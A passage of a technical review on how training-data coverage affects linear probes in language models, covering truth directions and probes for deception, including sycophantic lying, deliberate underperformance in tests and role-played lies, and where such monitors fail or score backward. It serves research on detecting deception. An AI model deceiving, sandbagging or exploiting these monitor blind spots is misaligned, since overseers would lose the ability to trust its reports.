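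R is the half-gain size with mixed samples divided by the half-gain size with the variant's own samples. Suppose a variant's half-gain size is 10 with its own samples, and the mix contains six variants in equal numbers. If only the variant's own samples help, it takes 60 mixed samples to include 10 of them, so R is 6. If every sample helps equally, 10 mixed samples are enough, so R is 1.

G is the fraction of the full mix's improvement that remains after removing the variant. With G = 0.5, the other variants alone produce half of that improvement.

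T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one variant and tested on the others. It requires no learning curves.

The table gives the medians. "Generated" samples come from the language models, and "real" ones come from the same sources as the test data.

| Concept | Samples | Half-gain size, own variant | Half-gain size, mixed | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction followed | Generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
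| Instruction followed | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Harmful reply | Generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Harmful reply | Real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| High-stakes situation | Generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes situation | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

A typical variant needs 7 to 11 generated samples, or 9 to 17 real ones, when the set is devoted to that variant, and these numbers are similar across concepts. The concepts differ only when a set mixes variants. A mixed set about high-stakes situations works almost as well for each variant as a devoted set, but a mixed set about instruction following is about five times less efficient.

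The mixed half-gain size is the own-variant size times R, so the logs of the own-variant size and R add up to the log of the mixed size. With generated samples, instruction following needs about 10 times as many mixed samples as the other two concepts, a gap of 0.99 on a base-10 log scale. The difference in own-variant size accounts for 0.21 of that gap, and the remaining 0.78, or 79%, is due to coverage. With real samples, the coverage share is 66%, and leaving out any one variant moves it to between 53% and 77%.

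Instruction following also has six variants, while the others have four, which raises the highest R one would expect. This difference could increase R by at most a factor of 1.5, or 0.18 on the log scale, so it explains only a small part of the 0.78.

Results for single variants are less regular than the medians. One variant of instruction following, in which the model repeats an earlier answer, needed 20 generated samples of its own but about 600 mixed ones. Its R of 32 is far above 6, so the other variants' samples apparently interfered. However, the R for a single variant can be uncertain by a factor of ten.

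Transfer between forms can also be mostly one-way. A probe trained only on real examples of unjustified refusal performed close to chance on every other kind of instruction-following failure, but a probe trained on those other failures still achieved 85% of the mixed set's improvement on unjustified refusals. Leaving refusals out would therefore do little harm here, while training only on them would capture the concept poorly. With generated samples, the probe trained without refusals achieved only 39% of the improvement.

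### Estimating the need in advance

T is cheap to measure, so Checkervarty proposes using it to predict R:

R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T),

where K is the number of variants. The formula is a straight line between two extremes. If transfer is perfect, T is 1 and R is 1. If a probe trained on one variant only guesses on the others, T is 0.5 and R equals K.

For instruction following with real samples, K is 6 and T is 0.59, so the formula gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. A variant needs 17 samples of its own, so the predicted mixed half-gain size is 5.1 × 17 = 87, compared with a measured 75.

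The formula does worse on generated samples, which are what a researcher without real data would have. For these samples, T is 0.80 and the formula gives 3.0, but the measured value is 5.3 in the table above, or 6.3 after first taking the median for each variant. The prediction was within a factor of two for 12 of 14 variants with real samples and 8 of 13 with generated ones. T also doesn't correctly rank the variants within a concept. A researcher could use it to tell that instruction following needs more data than high-stakes situations, but not which failures to collect more of. The ranking of concepts is also less certain because it is based on only three.

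Getting most of the improvement also requires collecting more samples than the half-gain size. Reaching 90% of it takes nine times that many samples if k is 1 and three times that many if k is 2.

### Perpendicular directions that still transfer

Checkervarty computed a difference-in-means direction for each variant. One variant's direction separated another variant's generated positives and negatives with an AUROC of 0.95 for high-stakes situations, 0.85 for harmful replies and 0.82 for instruction following, even though the variants' directions were about equally close to perpendicular under all three concepts. Checkervarty measured this by the effective number of separate directions, which was between 3.4 and 4.0 for sets of four or five variants. Four directions of equal length would give 3.4 if every pair had a cosine of about 0.24, and 4.0 if all were perpendicular.

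Detection can be good even when the cosine is low, because AUROC depends on the gap between the mean positive and negative scores relative to the spread of the scores. If two variants' directions have a cosine of 0.2, scoring the second variant with the first variant's direction keeps 20% of the distance between the second variant's positive and negative means. If that distance is 10 times the standard deviation of the scores, the remaining gap is 2 standard deviations, and for normally distributed scores the AUROC is 0.92. If the distance is 3 standard deviations, the remaining gap is 0.6 and the AUROC is 0.66.

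This may or may not explain the difference between the three concepts. A related measure, which compares the distance between positives and negatives with the spread within each group, did not predict how many samples a variant needed.

Directions can have low cosine similarity even when they don't come from different variants. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten probes trained on different subsets of the same data had an average pairwise cosine of 0.25. The paper's explanation is that in a space with so many dimensions, many weakly related directions can classify about equally well.

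On real samples, how much transfer varies between concepts depends on the method. Trained probes transferred with a median AUROC of 0.59 for instruction following, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.87 for high-stakes situations. Difference-in-means directions transferred poorly for all three, at 0.60 to 0.63. So one variant can substitute for another with trained probes, but with difference-in-means directions this holds only on generated text, which may be more uniform than real conversations. A high-stakes direction extracted by averaging real clinical notes may therefore fail on chatbot conversations.

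### From even mixes to a 90/10 set

Checkervarty deliberately changed the mix only by removing a variant altogether, not by varying the shares step by step. The detailed prompt specified the variants in rotation, so the generated mixes were roughly even. The real mixes were less even because their shares followed the sizes of the source datasets. For example, chatbot conversations made up 54% of the high-stakes samples.

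Those uneven sets give a rough check on the effect of a smaller share. If a variant learns only from its own samples, R should equal 1 divided by its share, which is K only when the mix is even. One set of harmful replies, drawn from ordinary chatbot conversations and attempts to provoke harmful answers, made up 15% of its mix. It should therefore need about 6.6 times as many mixed samples as own samples (1/0.15), and the measured R was 6.8. Another variant, at 16%, had an R of only 2.7, so it evidently learned from the rest of the set. Each R is a single noisy estimate, and neither comes from a test that varied the share in steps.

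By the same reasoning, the breakfast questions at 10% of the researcher's set would have an R of at most 10, provided the bomb requests don't mislead the probe. Checkervarty's variants typically needed about 10 samples of their own for a trained probe to make half of its possible improvement on them. If the breakfast questions need the same number, the 100 pairs already contain enough. Collecting 1,000 pairs at the same split would supply 100 breakfast questions and probably produce most of the remaining improvement, but it would be wasteful because the other 900 pairs would be about bombs.

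For difference-in-means, those 1,000 pairs would be no substitute for balance, because the breakfast questions would still have a weight of only 0.1.

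## Does pooling many datasets give one general truth direction?

Researchers have pooled more datasets for truth than for most other concepts, with mixed results. Some find a single direction that separates true from false statements even on new topics, and others find a different direction for every task. Liu and colleagues' probe, trained on 41 datasets, falls in between, with about 70% accuracy on new datasets. These findings are partly compatible, because a pooled direction usually works for the kinds of truth in its training set, and most failures occur on kinds that were missing.

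### What goes wrong without negations

In 2023, *The Geometry of Truth* gave an early demonstration of how leaving out one variant of a statement can change the extracted truth direction. Its datasets include statements that a city is in a country, the same statements with "not" inserted, and comparisons of two numbers using "larger" or "smaller". In a middle layer of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the direction separating true from false city statements was roughly perpendicular to the direction for the negated versions. For "larger" and "smaller" comparisons, the directions from false to true were opposite in that model but aligned in the 70-billion-parameter version.

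The researchers suggest that a second feature, such as how closely a city and a country are associated, can be mistaken for truth. The table gives invented values for both features.

| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 2 |

With affirmative statements alone, the difference-in-means is (2, 4), which weights association more than truth. It gives the true statement "Paris is not in Japan" a score of 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6 and the false statement "Paris is not in France" a score of 6, so it gets every negation backward. Adding more affirmative statements would not help, because the two features always agree in them. Negated statements alone give (2, −4), and an even mix gives (2, 0), which is truth alone. With 90% affirmative and 10% negated statements,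 the direction is (2, 3.2) and still gets negations backward. In this example, negated statements must make up more than 37.5% of the set before the direction ranks them correctly.

Text probability is a real feature that behaves this way. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was 0.85 for affirmative city statements and −0.63 for negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country.

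Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. For probes trained on statements about cities, most of the gain was in accuracy on negated statements about Spanish words. Adding "smaller than" number comparisons to "larger than" ones also helped, although neither set resembles the other datasets. In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on these comparisons were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The pooled sets were also twice as large, but as the example shows, adding more affirmative statements could not have corrected the errors on negated ones.

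Steering results were less consistent. The researchers added each direction to the activations for false statements about Spanish words and measured the effect on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model treats them like true statements). In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding negated city statements to the city statements raised the effect of the difference-in-means direction from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26, and the researchers had no explanation for this drop, since the pooled set gave more accurate probes.

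### A general direction and a polarity direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the idea of a second feature into a model of the activations. They approximate the activation of a statement as

μ + τG + τσP,

where μ is the mean for the statement's dataset, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and σ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. G is the general truth direction. Along P, true statements lie above false ones if they are affirmative, but the order is reversed if they are negated.

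Subtracting the mean for false statements from the mean for true ones gives 2(G + P) for affirmative statements and 2(G − P) for negated ones. If a dataset has equal numbers of both, P cancels out, leaving 2G. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, G classified both kinds of statement well on topics left out of training. Classifying with P gave correct results for affirmative statements but wrong ones for nearly all negated statements.

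Bürger and colleagues then built a lie detector from G that corrects for negation and statement length. They trained it on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements from six topics. It was 94% accurate on new topics and 75% accurate on statements joined by "and" or "or", which it had not been trained on. On 104 clear-cut replies from role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem, it distinguished lies from honest answers with 95% accuracy. Logistic regression trained on the same data did equally well on new topics but reached only 79% on the role-play replies.

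G and P do not capture every difference between true and false statements. When Bürger and colleagues removed both from the training activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it did not transfer to other statements. They conclude that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth, which is why they used equal numbers of statements from each topic. A probe trained on what remained did transfer to "and" and "or" statements if its training set included some with "and", so certain kinds of statement also share some structure that others lack.

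In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found a cosine of −0.415 between the affirmative and negated directions. The affirmative direction reached an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones, so it nearly always ranked false negated statements above true ones. Averaging the two directions gave an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements.

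If the affirmative and negated directions have the same length, the weighted-average formula gives the pooled direction a cosine of −0.32 with the negated direction when the mix is 90% affirmative. The cosine passes zero at about 71% affirmative and reaches 0.54 at an even split. Balancing the mix therefore helps more with truth than with most of the refusal groups, whose directions have positive cosines with each other.

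Balancing the set does not help every extraction method. Vicidomini computed the leading principal component of the pair differences from a set containing both polarities, without subtracting their mean. Skipping that subtraction is nearly equivalent to flipping the sign of every other difference. The component had a cosine of 0.96 with the polarity direction P and 0.16 with G. Because the method ignores signs, P does not cancel, and the component aligns with the longer of the two. The cosine of −0.415 between the directions from the two polarities implies that P is about 1.6 times as long as G.

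### The case against one direction

The strongest evidence against a general truth direction comes from tests on a model's own answers. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and reported results mainly for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

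Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. The word "orthogonal" in the paper's title overstates this, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, not 90. The most similar pair, trained on two sets of general-knowledge questions, had a cosine above 0.7. When the researchers forced the probes to use few dimensions, most pairs shared less than 15% of those dimensions.

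Azizian and colleagues found that pooling datasets did not give one general truth direction. A probe trained on six of their seven datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best linear combination they found of directions from probes trained on each of the six datasets separately also did worse than the probe trained on the seventh. A more flexible classifier, which chose among 16 small neural networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

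They conclude that models have several incompatible geometries of truth. But in the same experiments, one linear probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse on each than a specialized probe. A single direction could therefore cover all seven tasks, as long as all seven were in the training set.

Adding the seven separate probes worked about as well as training on all the data. Directions with positive cosines reinforce one another when added, and only opposed directions cancel, so this result does not show that the probe directions are perpendicular. Azizian and colleagues take it as evidence that they are, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere.

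A simple calculation shows how broad pooling can help and still fall well short of a specialized direction. Suppose there are k tasks with directions of equal length, and every pair has cosine c. Their average has a cosine of

√((1 + (k − 1)c) / k)

with each task in the pool, and

c√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

with a new task that has the same cosine c to all the others. The table shows the results for c = 0.2.

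| Tasks pooled | Cosine with a task in the pool | Cosine with a new task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Unlimited | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Each added task raises the cosine with the directions of new tasks, but never above √c. The tasks in this example share a component, yet the best combination of six directions has a cosine of only 0.35 with the seventh, because the rest of the seventh direction is specific to its task. Failing to reconstruct the seventh direction from the other six is therefore not evidence against a shared direction.

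With 40 tasks, the two cosines are nearly equal. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that adding the test dataset to their pool improved difference-in-means only slightly.

### Directions shared by some kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models contain truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work everywhere to ones that work for only one kind of truth. They built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. They added two kinds of lying and three existing honesty tests, in which a model plays a role, hides a bad motive for a trade, or deliberately underperforms.

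In the sycophantic-lying dataset, a model answers a science question and then sees it again with a message from a supposed expert who prefers a different answer. If the model switches answers, the reply counts as a lie. In the expectation-inverted dataset, the user asks for statements from a dishonest person, so a true statement doesn't follow the request and counts as a lie.

On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The same probes scored about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying, which is close to chance. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, partly because that dataset reverses the labels. A single probe trained on all the datasets still did well on each of them.

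Ying and colleagues see this as proof that general directions exist even where probes trained on one dataset fail to find them. But a direction that separates true from false in every dataset need not be a feature that the model uses in all of them. The average of ten perpendicular directions of equal length has a cosine of 0.32 with each of them. If each dataset's positives and negatives are 10 standard deviations apart along their own direction, they are still 3.2 apart along the average, which gives an AUROC of about 0.99. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that their general direction may be a sum of separate directions like this. Good performance on a kind of truth that was missing from training is better evidence for a shared feature. Performance holds up in that test for the five basic kinds of truth but not for sycophantic lying.

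To look for directions shared by some kinds of truth but not all, they erased one kind from the activations, so that no linear probe could read it, and then trained new probes on the edited activations. Probes for the remaining kinds still worked perfectly on their own data. Some still transferred to one another, but others no longer did.

Suppose logic, definitions and facts share a direction, and definitions and facts also have directions of their own. Erasing logic removes the shared direction. A probe can still detect false definitions, but only through the direction specific to definitions, so it no longer transfers to facts. If definitions and facts also shared a direction that logic lacks, the probe would still transfer. The mixed results therefore suggest that different subsets of the kinds share different directions.

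Ying and colleagues fitted a model of such overlaps to all the transfer scores. Directions shared by three to six datasets, such as one for ethics, definitions and logic, had the largest role in the fitted model. The fit penalizes the total number of directions, which favors shared ones, so it is weak evidence about how many directions are specific to one dataset. The researchers did find specific directions with a separate procedure, in which they repeatedly trained a probe on several datasets together and removed its direction. Most of the directions left over worked on one dataset and were near chance on the others.

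The specific directions worked better than the general one for steering. On factual questions in a smaller Llama model, they raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects are small, and the test favors directions from factual datasets. The sycophancy direction did more harm than the general one, so including sycophancy in the pool may be why the general direction does worse on this task.

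### Low cosines are weak evidence

Ying and colleagues found that the cosine between probes is a poor guide to how well they transfer across datasets, though much of the case for separate truth directions relies on low cosines. The ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs of datasets, including some with almost perfect transfer. It explained 56% of the variation in AUROC across pairs, while a version that weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it explained 98%.

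For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the activations have a standard deviation of 10 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, the first dimension dominates both probes' scores, and the weighted cosine is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83. For centered data, the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores. It explains transfer well, but computing it requires test data and a probe already trained on the test dataset, so it cannot replace a transfer test.

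Noise also lowers cosines. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed the mean difference between right and wrong answers for each of three benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science), high-school biology and TruthfulQA. In five models, most cosines between these directions were below 0.17, and the highest was 0.31. They conclude that the models have separate directions for different kinds of correctness.

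The transfer results for science and biology suggest otherwise. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the science direction raised accuracy on biology by 20 percentage points over choosing the most probable answer, while the biology direction gave no improvement. The benchmark provides only 10 to 30 examples per subject for computing a direction, so the biology direction was probably too noisy for its cosine similarity to mean much.

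The science direction transferred poorly to TruthfulQA, raising accuracy by 5 to 13 points in the three smaller models, compared with 38 to 45 points for TruthfulQA's own direction. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, so the false answer is often the more probable one. Probability may therefore help identify true answers to ordinary questions but mislead on TruthfulQA, much as it helps with affirmative statements but misleads on negated ones. Armstrong and colleagues did not test this explanation. Another possibility is that TruthfulQA's correct answers share a style, such as caution, that a direction can pick up without detecting truth.

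TruthfulQA may also explain a low score that Vicidomini attributes to pooling. A single direction reached an AUROC of 0.638 on a mix of TruthfulQA and simple facts, compared with 0.841 for a full probe. On the facts alone, the scores were 0.792 and 0.854. Vicidomini infers that the truth direction varies with the material. But a single direction reached only 0.656 on TruthfulQA alone, so mixing the datasets may have lowered the score only slightly.

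### Layers, prompts and difficulty

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied several choices that differ between studies. They trained probes at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on statements about cities and on arithmetic.

Much of the disagreement about negation comes from studying different layers. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative city statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, but in the middle layers it transferred well. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional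 picture as a stage in the model's processing.

If G and P are perpendicular, those figures imply that the cosine between the affirmative and negated directions is about −0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12, and rises toward 1 in later layers. A direction extracted from the same mix of statements can therefore classify negated statements backward at one layer and correctly at another. *The Geometry of Truth* describes the same progression in Llama 2, with the two directions going from opposite to perpendicular to aligned.

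The prompt also affects the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those extracted without the question. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to facts when the model was given bare statements, but its average AUROC on facts was 0.96 when the prompt included an instruction to judge the statement. Without such an instruction, the model may not check whether an equation is correct, in which case its activations would contain no result for a probe to detect.

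Probes scored lower on harder statements, even when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. Without an instruction, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained the answer, but along a different direction. With three arithmetic operations, even a probe trained on the task itself scored only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct. Pooling cannot help much when the signal is that weak. The harder statements are also longer, so length may account for part of the drop.

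### Whose truth the labels describe

Azizian and colleagues most likely found these failures because they labeled answers that the model produces, while *The Geometry of Truth*, Bürger and colleagues, and Poulis and colleagues labeled statements that the model reads. Neither the layer nor the prompt explains the failures. Azizian and colleagues found similar ones at the last layer and at three-quarters of the model's depth, and in three model families, though they did not test earlier layers.

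A model often gives a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. It may then represent its answer as true, so a probe has to detect uncertainty or a calculation error rather than falsehood. Uncertainty about a biology fact and an error in arithmetic could easily leave different traces in the model's activations. *The Geometry of Truth* excludes correct question answering from its definition of truth. Liu and colleagues also used correct and incorrect answers, and the modest accuracy of their probe fits this explanation.

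Sycophantic lying doesn't fit as neatly, because the model had given a different answer when asked alone. Post-training seems to reduce how well a pooled direction transfers to this kind of lying. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on four of the basic kinds of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying before post-training and 0.62 after it. Even the higher figure is well below what a probe trained on sycophantic lying achieves.

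The type of probe matters mostly when the test data differ greatly from the training data, as in Bürger and colleagues' role-play test. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, logistic regression and difference-in-means performed almost equally well on new datasets. None of these studies trained probes on both kinds of label using the same questions, layer and prompt. That experiment would show how much of the disagreement comes from using "truth" to mean two different things, rather than from truth directions themselves.

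## How does the direction perform on forms that were rare or missing?

If the two variant directions have a cosine of 0.2, including ten breakfast questions among the 100 refusals raises the pooled direction's cosine with the breakfast direction only from 0.20 to 0.30. But a researcher who has ten examples, rather than none, can give them more weight or use them to check whether the direction works on that variant.

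### Good averages, bad variants

Suppose a probe flags 95% of refusals of dangerous requests but only 20% of refusals of unanswerable questions. If 90% of the refusals in a test set are of the first kind and 10% are of the second, the probe flags 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5% of all refusals. A second probe flags 88% of the first kind and 80% of the second, or 87.2% overall. Anyone who compares only the totals will choose the first probe, even though it misses four out of five refusals of unanswerable questions.

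Overall AUROC can hide the same failure. If both kinds of refusal share one set of negatives and the majority kind makes up about 90% of refusals, an AUROC of 0.98 for the majority and 0.50 for the minority gives 0.93 overall.

A worst-variant score is the lowest score on any variant, here 20% for the first probe and 80% for the second. It is reliable only if the test set has enough examples of each variant. With only ten breakfast refusals, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to be too low. If a probe's true rate is 80% on each of ten variants and the test set has 50 examples of each, the lowest score will be about 71% on average, by chance alone.

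For missing variants, the usual method is leave-one-variant-out testing. The researcher trains the probe on all variants except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each variant. The result estimates how the probe would do on a form that nobody thought to include, but the estimate is probably optimistic because every variant tested was familiar enough to make the list. If two variants are near-duplicates, leaving out only one of them tests very little.

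### Probes for sixteen kinds of deception

Deception takes many forms, and a monitor may have to catch some that were missing from its training data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes for different forms. Each probe is trained on simple statements of fact. Every statement appears twice, once after a system prompt calling for honesty and once after one calling for deception, and the probe learns to distinguish the two cases from the activations on the statement. These activations exclude the last five tokens, so the probe can't simply rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

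Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 23 such prompt pairs based on a taxonomy of deception. Sixteen pairs target types of deception such as white lies, evasion, concealment and forgery, and seven are controls for non-deceptive behavior such as joking or protecting privacy. Another 34 pairs ask for honesty or dishonesty in general but frame the request differently, for example as an identity or a role. The researchers tested the probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers written by Gemma-2-9B. The table compares a general honesty probe from earlier work with the best type-specific probe for each dataset.

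| Dataset | General probe | Best type-specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Underperforming on purpose in tests | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

It makes some sense that a probe for dishonesty under pressure did best on lies told under pressure, and that a concealment probe did best on deliberate underperformance. On the pressure dataset, the general probe ranked truthful answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The general probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while a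 probe for outright lies correctly scored it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the general probe treats telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The general probe also flagged harmless fiction as deceptive.

The best single probe, chosen on held-out samples from three of the datasets, had an average AUROC of 0.721 across all ten. The 0.797 average for matched probes is an upper bound, because the researchers chose the highest-scoring probe for each dataset after seeing the scores. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and the smallest dataset has only 54 examples, which leaves an uncertainty of at least about ±0.07 on an AUROC of 0.7.

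However, luck doesn't explain the whole gain. The probe that scored best on one half of a dataset also scored best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. The researchers also generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types. The matching probe ranked in the top three for eight types, compared with about three by chance, and beat the general probe for 12. But many of the probes detected evasion, hoaxes and forgery well, which suggests that they share a signal of deceptive intent. The scores of the probes for six types, including evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85. The 16 types therefore probably correspond to far fewer directions.

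Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and measured how much of the variation in their scores each design choice explained. The prompt pair explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the prompt pair explained 71.0%. These percentages depend on how widely each choice varies, and the pairs range from forgery to general honesty, whereas every set of facts consists of short statements used the same way in training. Still, the result suggests that a researcher gains more from choosing the right kind of deception to contrast than from collecting more kinds of facts.

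Natarajan and colleagues conclude that an organization should decide which kinds of deception it is worried about and build probes for those, perhaps several at once. This advice is sound when the threat is known, but it helps less against a kind of deception that nobody has listed, and even the matched probes were weak on underperformance and pressure. Probes trained directly on part of each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contain much more information than the matched probes use. The experiment also leaves out an obvious comparison, a single probe trained on all 16 types together.

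### Training on a mix of lies

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested a mix of lie types. They trained one probe on a standard training set and four others on the same set plus examples from DolusChat, a collection of honest and dishonest chatbot answers. Of these four, one got only fabrications, one only omissions, one only exaggerations and one all three. They then tested all five probes on four other kinds of lie, in which a model misstates whether it is a human or an AI, hides that it knows the user's gender, picks wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects, or denies knowing how to do something dangerous.

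The full mix was not the best training set for any of the four. It had the lowest average at the shallower of two layers and nearly the lowest at the deeper one. Training on omissions worked best for denied knowledge at both layers. The probe trained without any DolusChat examples did best on the secret about the user's gender, so adding any kind of lie made it worse.

Moustafa and colleagues suggest that combining lie types makes the signal less distinct. The lower score could also come from having fewer examples of each type. They used 1,000 DolusChat examples, and a mix of that size would have had about a third as many examples of each type as a set devoted to that type. They ran no significance tests, so small differences between the bars may be noise. The experiment does show that adding forms to a training set does not always help with forms that are still missing.

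Some of the failures were worse than guessing. In a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, a logistic probe trained on fabrications had an AUROC of 0.76 on lies about being human or an AI, but 0.14 on denied knowledge, where it usually gave honest answers a higher deception score than lies. Its four scores average 0.49, about the same as guessing, even though the probe is useful for one form and reliably backward for another. Training on more fabrications wouldn't correct the backward result, just as adding more affirmative statements doesn't make a truth direction work on negated ones.

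### Lying on request and lying unprompted

Most training examples of deception come from models that researchers told to deceive, but a monitor has to catch deception that nobody requested. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For instructed deception, the system prompt told the model to fabricate, omit or be honest. For spontaneous deception, the prompt described a situation with an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether the answer was honest.

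The table gives the accuracy of probes trained in one setting and tested in the other. The first column of results is for separating deceptive answers from honest ones, with both classes weighted equally. The other three are for a classifier that labels each answer as fabrication, omission or honesty.

| Trained on → tested on | Deceptive or honest | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
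| Instructed → instructed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spontaneous → instructed | 98.0% | 100% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Spontaneous → spontaneous | 93.4% | 92.5% | 77.1% | 94.5% |
| Instructed → spontaneous | 89.3% | 16.4% | 39.3% | 99.5% |

Training on spontaneous deception was nearly enough to detect instructed deception. With training on instructed deception instead, the simple probe lost only a few points, but the three-way classifier recognized just 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications. Part of this difference may come from the choice of token, since the simple probe, which scored 89.3%, was trained on the last token of the prompt, while the classifier was trained on the answers. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that has learned them also detects the obvious cases. Every training set included both fabrications and omissions, so the experiment doesn't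 show whether a probe trained only on fabrications would detect omissions.

Steering gave the opposite asymmetry for fabrication, with the instructed direction having the larger effect. On prompts where the model rarely fabricated, with an average fabrication score of 6 out of 100, adding the instructed direction raised the score to 85, and adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. When the model was told to fabricate, subtracting the instructed direction cut the score from 93 to 7, and subtracting the spontaneous direction cut it to 38. However, the spontaneous direction was better at inducing omissions on spontaneous prompts, with a score of 88 against 76 for the instructed direction.

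These steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where the instructed and spontaneous directions for fabrication had a cosine of 0.05, compared with 0.52 over the answer tokens. A probe at that token could barely detect spontaneous deception (53% accuracy), yet the vector from the same token changed the model's behavior. A form missing from the dataset can therefore hurt detection much more than steering, or the reverse.

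In many probe datasets, such as the fixed statements of Natarajan and colleagues, the monitored model didn't write the text. In 2025, Kirch and colleagues tested the effect of such data for eight behaviors. They found that the damage varied by behavior, and that changing the topic domain usually did more harm than using text from another source. They expect that some probes, including those for deception, may fail on a model's natural behavior.

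### When a combination is missing

A dataset can contain every form of a behavior and still lack an important combination of features. In most training data for lie detectors, the honest answer is also the one that follows instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the honest answer does not follow instructions. They asked three language models to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician and collected 8,916 answers. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it suited the character.

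They ran eight earlier probes on these answers and added a ninth of their own. The table gives the AUROC of five of them on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Formatting conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
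| DolusChat, 129,776 answers | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

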